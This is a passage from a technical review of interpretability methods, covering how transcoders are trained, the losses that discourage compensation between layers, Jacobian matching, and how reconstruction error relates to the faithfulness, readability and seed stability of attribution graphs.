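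The effect on an attribution graph is uncertain. Finetuning on KL divergence alone led to much higher squared error than finetuning on KL divergence and squared error together, but almost the same prediction quality. A transcoder that ignores directions that barely affect the output would therefore have larger error nodes. But the replacement score weights errors by their influence on the output, so these larger errors might lower it only slightly.

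Other evaluations of the finetuned autoencoders gave mixed results. Karvonen used SAEBench, a collection of tests of how useful an autoencoder's features are. One test measures whether researchers can use features to change a single fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as its language. Finetuning improved this score for ReLU autoencoders and lowered it for TopK ones. Autoencoders trained end to end from the start made good predictions but did notably worse than those trained on squared error on this and several other tests.

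Karvonen suggests that the lack of shuffling may be responsible, although increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 texts made little difference. Another possibility is that end-to-end features are closer to what the model uses but harder for people to interpret. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Transcoders trained end to end

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on transcoders in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained PLTs and CLTs on the KL divergence of the final output in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The transcoders used BatchTopK with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer.

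When researchers replace all MLPs at once, the encoders can read either the original model's activations or those of the running replacement model, which contain errors from earlier layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate PLTs for each case and then tested them in both. The table shows the increase in prediction loss:

| Inputs during training | Tested on original inputs | Tested on running inputs |
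|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Running | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The transcoders, like the CLTs, worked well only on the type of input used in training. A transcoder that closely imitated its MLP would do about equally well on both types of input, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors.

Suppose two MLPs each add 5 along some direction in the residual stream. If the first transcoder adds 4 and the second adds 6, the total is still 10, so a loss on the model's final output doesn't penalize either error, while a per-layer loss would penalize both. If a researcher then restores the original first MLP but keeps the second transcoder, the total becomes 11.

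In an attribution graph, transcoders trained on running inputs would therefore receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Transcoders trained on original inputs would avoid this mismatch, but they could still compensate for each other, since a later transcoder can learn to predict an earlier one's usual error from the original activations.

PLTs trained with only one MLP replaced at a time were more robust. Each raised the prediction loss by 0.13–0.19 on its own, and all four together raised it by 0.56–0.99. If the ends of the two ranges refer to the same transcoders, the combined increase was 8–30% larger than the sum of the separate increases. Most of the increase in this shallow model was therefore additive, though errors have more opportunity to compound in a deeper one.

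End-to-end training also seems to have made the features less interpretable. In an automated test, a language model had to pick out the one text in a set on which a feature was inactive. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, which divides weight matrices into simple parts, scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained end to end.

The end-to-end features also depended more on the random seed. To measure this, the researchers matched each feature to the most similar one from another training run and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.81 for PLTs trained layer by layer and 0.44 for PLTs trained end to end. For CLTs, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have several equally faithful descriptions.

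These results are a strong reason not to use KL divergence alone, and they agree with Braun and colleagues' findings on autoencoders. But the experiment used a single small model, and the transcoders were baselines for a competing method. It also left out the loss on later layers that had worked best for autoencoders.

### Discouraging compensation between layers

Another way to stop transcoders from compensating for each other is to test them in combination with original layers during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* to study how training for long step-by-step reasoning had changed a 7-billion-parameter model. Their adapters are transcoders that imitate only the difference between the MLPs before and after this training. The earlier model's MLPs remain in place, and the adapters' outputs are added to the MLPs' outputs.

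The training loss has four equally weighted terms, in addition to a sparsity penalty:

- the KL divergence of the final output
- the normalized squared error of the residual stream at every layer
- the KL divergence when activations from the replacement model pass through the remaining original layers
- the KL divergence when activations from the original model pass through the remaining replacement layers

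The last two are called bridging losses. In the example above, the first transcoder adds 4 and the original second MLP then adds 5. The total is 9 instead of 10, so a bridging loss penalizes the first transcoder even though the complete set of transcoders gives the right answer.

With 28 layers, there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to mix original and replacement layers. Hu and colleagues consider only mixtures that switch once between the two. To save compute, they choose one switching point at random for each training step.

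The adapters seemed to imitate their own layers rather than rely on later ones to correct mistakes, since replacing only some layers always did less damage than replacing all of them. Without the bridging losses, the squared error stayed low, but replacing some of the layers did more damage to the predictions, especially when these were the last layers. A low squared error at every layer therefore did not ensure that later layers would respond correctly.

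Hu and colleagues also drew attribution graphs with the adapters, and traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 of roughly 229,000 features. Removing these features from the adapters shortened the model's answers by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, but slightly lowered its accuracy.

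This is good evidence that the features affect hesitation in the original model. It doesn't show that the additional losses improved the graphs, because the researchers didn't compare these graphs with ones from adapters trained layer by layer. The same losses might also work less well for ordinary transcoders, because the difference between two MLPs is much easier to imitate than a whole MLP, and the adapters had only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer.

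### Do per-layer targets ensure the right steps?

The case for per-layer targets is that they limit how far a transcoder can depart from the model's steps. Olah (2025) compares this to sorting algorithms in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic. Two algorithms can sort the same list in very different ways, but if both must have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. A PLT likewise has to predict each MLP's output using a single layer of features.

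The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because an early feature can write a later MLP's output directly, as in the hand-built logic network. Olah shows that a transcoder for a single layer can also be unfaithful.

His example is a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1, with some set to zero. Trained on these, a transcoder learns almost exactly the two neurons for each input. Olah then included one fixed example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), as about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature of the form

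$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature detects the repeated example, p, and writes its complete answer. This lowers the sparsity penalty because only one feature is active, whereas the network's own method would need three. But the network itself has no mechanism for recognizing p and processes it like any other input.

For example, if λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder's first three outputs are all 1, matching the network's. If the first input drops to 0.9, the network's outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder's are all 0.9. An attribution graph for p would have no error in these outputs, but would wrongly show each of them depending on all three inputs.

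Such a feature forms only if an example repeats in the transcoder's training data and there is pressure to be sparse. In Olah's experiments, the product of the amount of repetition and the sparsity pressure determined whether the feature appeared. Internet text contains many repeated passages, including software licenses, so the CLT graph in which Gemma 2 2B seemed to have memorized the MIT license might reflect memorization by the CLT, but no one has tested this. A language model may also have memorized a repeated passage, in which case a feature specific to that passage would be faithful.

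### Matching how the outputs respond

The transcoder's mistake is visible in its Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{TC} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

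Olah proposes adding the squared difference between them to the training loss:

$$L_J = \|J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 here. Calculating complete Jacobians for a language model would be very expensive, but it is enough to compare their effects on random vectors v:

$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v\|^2$$

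In effect, training nudges the input in a random direction and penalizes the transcoder if its output moves differently from the MLP's. In the toy example, this removed the memorizing feature, but some ordinary features were still slightly distorted.

Matching Jacobians is promising for circuit tracing because perturbation tests also measure how later activations respond to a change. However, the Jacobian describes only the response to very small changes, while researchers often reverse features or amplify them severalfold. A transcoder could match the Jacobian and still respond wrongly to these larger changes.

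Olah also describes how a transcoder can cheat by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but strongly affect the Jacobian. An L1 penalty barely penalizes such features. A tanh penalty helps because it is closer to counting active features.

Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model uses ten neurons to represent one concept, and each neuron also helps to represent others, activating them makes the MLP slightly sensitive to those other concepts. Olah regards this sensitivity as a side effect of superposition that a transcoder should leave out. How closely to match the Jacobian is therefore an open question. The note, which Olah calls very preliminary, tests the method only in the toy model.

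### Fewer connections between features

Researchers have also used the Jacobian to make circuits simpler. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. In addition to the reconstruction errors, the loss penalizes the connections between their features:

$$L = L_{rec} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial z_i^{out}}{\partial z_j^{in}} \right|$$

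With TopK autoencoders, at most k² of these derivatives are nonzero on any token (1,024 if k is 32), which makes the penalty practical to compute. The penalty changes which features describe the MLP's computation. This method keeps the original MLP between the two sets of features, whereas a transcoder trains a new function to imitate it.

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Staircase autoencoder and compares it with Jacobian autoencoders and ordinary TopK autoencoders. In this design, each layer can use all the features of earlier layers as well as a new set, so a concept that persists through the model doesn't need a new feature at every layer. About 55–75% of the active features at a given layer came from earlier layers, which is consistent with the repetition of features across layers that motivated CLTs.

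The SCALAR benchmark ranks the connections between two autoencoders by strength, keeps only the strongest n, and measures the KL divergence from the original model's output. The score is the area under the curve of this divergence plotted against n. A low score means a few connections are enough to preserve the model's predictions. The main tests used a four-layer model with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare.

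Across the MLPs, the Jacobian autoencoders' total score was 8.5% better than that of TopK autoencoders. Their scores were better in the two middle layers, by 24.5% and 9.6%, and worse in the first and last. The researchers suspect poor tuning in the first layer, where both scores were very small. They had to replace the model's normalization layers with a simpler function to make the Jacobian manageable. They could not train Jacobian autoencoders effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention.

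Staircase autoencoders improved on TopK by about 60%, but only on a relative score, which divides the area by the number of possible connections. This favors larger dictionaries. If one Staircase layer has four sets of features and the next has five, there are 4 × 5 = 20 times as many possible connections as between two ordinary autoencoders with one set each. The area could then be eight times as large and still give a relative score 60% lower. Across the MLP blocks, the absolute scores of Staircase autoencoders were better than TopK's in the first layer and worse in the other three. The relative improvement is therefore weak evidence that they would make a circuit easier to read. Fillingham and colleagues report that the relative gains also held on GPT-2, but they did not test transcoders or attribution graphs.

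## Does a lower reconstruction error give a more faithful and readable graph?

Among transcoders of the same design, those with lower reconstruction error usually give graphs with higher replacement scores, but these graphs are not reliably more faithful to the model. Larger dictionaries have lower error, but their features are narrower, and in Anthropic's tests the larger dictionaries predicted the effects of perturbations slightly worse than smaller ones did.

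### How error falls with size and L0

Two settings lower the error of any transcoder: the number of features, and how many of them can be active on a token. Zhuo and colleagues varied each setting separately for Cross-Layer TopK on Qwen3-8B-Base and trained a new CLT every time. With m features per layer and an average of k active features per layer, the error followed two power laws:

$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

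Doubling the number of features m lowers the FVU by about 11% of its value (1 − 2^−0.16), and doubling k lowers it by about 9% of its value. For example, doubling m would lower a CLT's FVU from 27.1% to about 24.2%.

If the first trend continued, halving the FVU would take 76 times as many features, which for this model means about 2.5 million features per layer and a CLT with 7 trillion parameters. Halving it by raising k alone would take about 74,000 active features per token, far too many for a readable graph. These figures are only a rough guide, because the experiments covered a narrow range of 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and 5 to 20 active ones.

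Ameisen and colleagues tested a wider range of CLT sizes, from 300,000 features in total to 10 million for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error on both models, while L0 stayed roughly constant on the 18-layer model and fell on Haiku. The larger CLTs also trained for more steps, so size alone doesn't account for the improvement.

Reconstruction errors are hard to compare between models. The largest Haiku CLT had three times as many features as the largest CLT for the 18-layer model and trained on about five times as much text, but its error was almost twice as high (21.7% against 11.5%).

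### Error and graph scores

Larger CLTs also did better on most of Anthropic's other measures. Their features scored higher on both automated interpretability tests, and their graphs had higher replacement and completeness scores, although the gains became smaller as size increased.

Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were closely correlated among transcoders of the same design, both on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B. But at the same error, skip transcoders had lower replacement scores than ordinary ones. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, JumpReLU had the second-best replacement score despite the worst reconstruction error (FVU). Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide for choosing between designs, though it is reasonable to use it when choosing between two sizes of the same design.

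Lindsey and colleagues also published what may be the only replacement scores for transcoders finetuned on the model's final prediction. They applied Karvonen's short finetune to a skip PLT for GPT-2, with the transcoders for all layers running at once:

| Measure | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| FVU | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

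The replacement model's predictions improved considerably, but its graphs got slightly worse. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for each other's errors, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment. Lindsey and colleagues did not pursue the method further but thought more weight on the squared error might have preserved the scores.

On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and applied a trained linear map to the output. This replacement preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though its FVU was substantially higher. Adding more trained terms lowered the FVU but did not improve the predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behavior. The comparison favors the neurons, however, because the linear map's training loss included the KL divergence, which the usual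 transcoder loss does not.

The choice of L0 also depends on how much a researcher plans to prune the graph. To get a graph with 20 features per token, a researcher can train a transcoder with an L0 of 20 and keep every feature, or train one with a higher L0 and prune. Lindsey and colleagues compared such combinations and found that, for a given graph size, both no pruning and very heavy pruning gave lower replacement scores. They recommend an L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of features wanted after pruning, which would be 100 to 200 here.

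This makes sense because sparsity in training limits how many features are active on each token, whichever prediction is being traced, while pruning removes the features that matter least for one particular prediction. Ameisen and colleagues arrived at a similar range by inspecting graphs, and generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds.

### Effects of perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues ran their perturbation tests of the local replacement model on CLTs of several sizes to see whether larger CLTs imitate the model's steps more faithfully. In some tests they changed an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic perturbation. In others they added a feature's encoder vector or a random vector.

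One layer after a change to an earlier feature, the cosine similarity is about 0.8 and the normalized squared error is about 0.4. Two vectors of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length, so the error at this point could come entirely from the direction of the response.

Over later layers, the two models' responses gradually diverged in direction, but their sizes could become badly wrong. For example, a response with a cosine similarity of 0.8 but three times the correct length has a normalized squared error of 3² + 1 − 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 5.2.

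The directions matched about equally well for CLTs of all dictionary sizes, and slightly worse for the largest. The errors in magnitude were worse for larger dictionaries. Lower reconstruction error on ordinary text therefore did not lead to better predictions of how the model responds to a change.

Part of the problem may have a cause that better transcoders would not correct. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes are wrong because the local replacement model keeps the normalization denominators fixed. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream vector, the original model divides by a number twice as large, while the local replacement model still divides by the old one. The next layer then receives an input twice as large as it should be.

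The rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing it is more favorable. The two results are compatible, because a rank correlation depends on the order of the effects, not their sizes. In the three graphs that Ameisen and colleagues plotted, few features had a large influence but no effect when removed, or the reverse. This is good evidence that graphs help researchers find the features that matter. But the 0.72 is a single average, so it doesn't show whether the correlation improves as reconstruction error falls.

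A graph can also mispredict the effect of a perturbation when the perturbation changes which features are active. Suppose TopK has a cutoff of 3.0 on some token and a feature has a pre-activation of 2.9. If removing an earlier feature raises the pre-activation to 3.1, the activation jumps from 0 to 3.1. An ordinary graph contains only the features that were active before the change, so it predicts no effect on this feature.

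Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested a public pair of autoencoders on consecutive layers of the small model Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder keeps 16 of 32,768 features per token. Removing one feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 84% of cases. The graph's predictions of the new activations had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li then added the predicted changes to the pre-activations of all features and reapplied the TopK rule, which reduced the error to 0.121.

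These corrected predictions described the features more accurately, but when Li used them to predict how the model's choice between singular and plural verbs would change, they were less accurate than the original graph's predictions. Features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the model's activations than actually occurred.

The jumps depend on the activation function. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, whose activations rise gradually from zero, the features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change, compared with 73–84% in the public TopK pairs. JumpReLU features also jump when they cross their thresholds, so graphs from JumpReLU transcoders may have a similar problem, but Li did not test them.

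Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on Jacobians also suggest that reconstruction error is a poor measure of faithfulness. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the MLP's most active neurons, without any trained correction, matched its Jacobian at least as well as a Gemma Scope transcoder did. Yet the neurons had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output, while the transcoder's error was much lower. Some of the neurons' agreement with the Jacobian is unsurprising, because they are part of the MLP itself.

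### Features that split

As dictionaries grow, a general feature often splits into several more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but every candidate was active on only some. Features also tended to be less general in larger CLTs.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A dictionary might contain a feature for New York, one for Los Angeles, and one for all other American cities. Someone who labels the last feature "American cities" would see it missing from a graph about New York and wrongly conclude that the model had not recognized an American city.

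Splitting makes graphs harder to read even when each feature is easy to interpret. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the answer and all three influenced the same later features.

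If a feature with an influence of 0.12 on the output splits into six parallel features with an influence of 0.02 each, the replacement and completeness scores can both stay the same. But the reader has six nodes to examine instead of one, and pruning is more likely to remove some of them.

Splitting also complicates perturbation tests. In the acronym graph, the group that promoted a D as the first letter had six features, while the group that promoted an A as the second letter had only one. Reversing that single feature barely affected the answer, and the researchers saw an effect only when they multiplied its activation by −5. They attribute the weak effect partly to the small size of the group. Anyone who tests one feature from a larger group could therefore underestimate the concept's importance.

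A smaller dictionary would have more general features, but it would also leave more of the computation in error nodes. Grouping features by hand avoids this tradeoff for a single prompt, but it takes a lot of work and makes prompts difficult to compare, because different members of a group may be active on each. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed. They suggest hierarchical dictionaries, such as Matryoshka designs, as a possible solution.

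### Unusual prompts

An average error also hides how much a transcoder's error varies between prompts. In the extreme case of the request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, error nodes hid what had led the model to refuse. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised, since few texts in the CLT's training data look like this request. Such prompts barely affect the average. If a transcoder has an error of 20% on 99% of tokens and 90% on the rest, the average is only 20.7%. Researchers studying attacks on a model are often interested in that 1%.

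Average graph scores don't fill this gap, because they are also computed on ordinary text. The scores of individual graphs are more useful, and Ameisen and colleagues used them to identify prompts on which their method worked poorly. The problem also occurs outside attacks. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are so common that researchers can't trace the important parts of the circuit.

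### Retraining with a different random seed

If a graph reflects the model's own steps, it should look similar when researchers retrain the dictionaries from a different random starting point. Li tested this with eight pairs of TopK autoencoders for two consecutive layers of Pythia-70M. Six pairs had different starting weights, and the other two had the same starting weights but a different order of training data.

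Reconstruction error was almost identical in all eight runs, with an FVU of 10.90% to 10.94% at the first layer and 15.5% to 15.6% at the second. The features differed between runs, so Li approximated each feature of one run as a combination of a few features from another. This makes it possible to translate a graph from one run into the features of the other and compare the two runs' graphs.

A translated graph lost much of its content when each run kept only the features active in that run. Most of the lost content was on features just below the TopK cutoff. For example, suppose two features have pre-activations of 3.1 and 3.0 in one run and 3.0 and 3.1 in another. If TopK keeps only one of them, the two graphs will show different features even though the pre-activations are nearly the same. A feature missing from one graph may therefore be only slightly weaker in that run, which a researcher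 can confirm by checking its pre-activation.

Li's experiment used autoencoders on a very small model. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, although they compared the features and not the resulting graphs. They counted how many features had a close match in a transcoder trained with another seed:

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Share of all features | Share of feature activity |
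|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of features that appeared in both training runs. In the widest transcoder, more than 86% of feature activity came from features with no close match in the other run, so most nodes in a graph traced with such a transcoder would probably have no direct counterpart after retraining.

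About 78% of the stable features in the narrowest transcoder and 48% in the widest closely matched a single MLP neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that neuron-like features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the MLP. Their figures for the widest transcoder do not fully support this, since about half of its stable features had no matching neuron.

A feature without a match may still reflect something in the model. Two transcoders can divide the same concept into different specific features, and a wider transcoder has more ways to divide it. The group of features might then be stable even though its members are not. The count of matching features can't distinguish this case from one where the unmatched features reflect nothing in the model.
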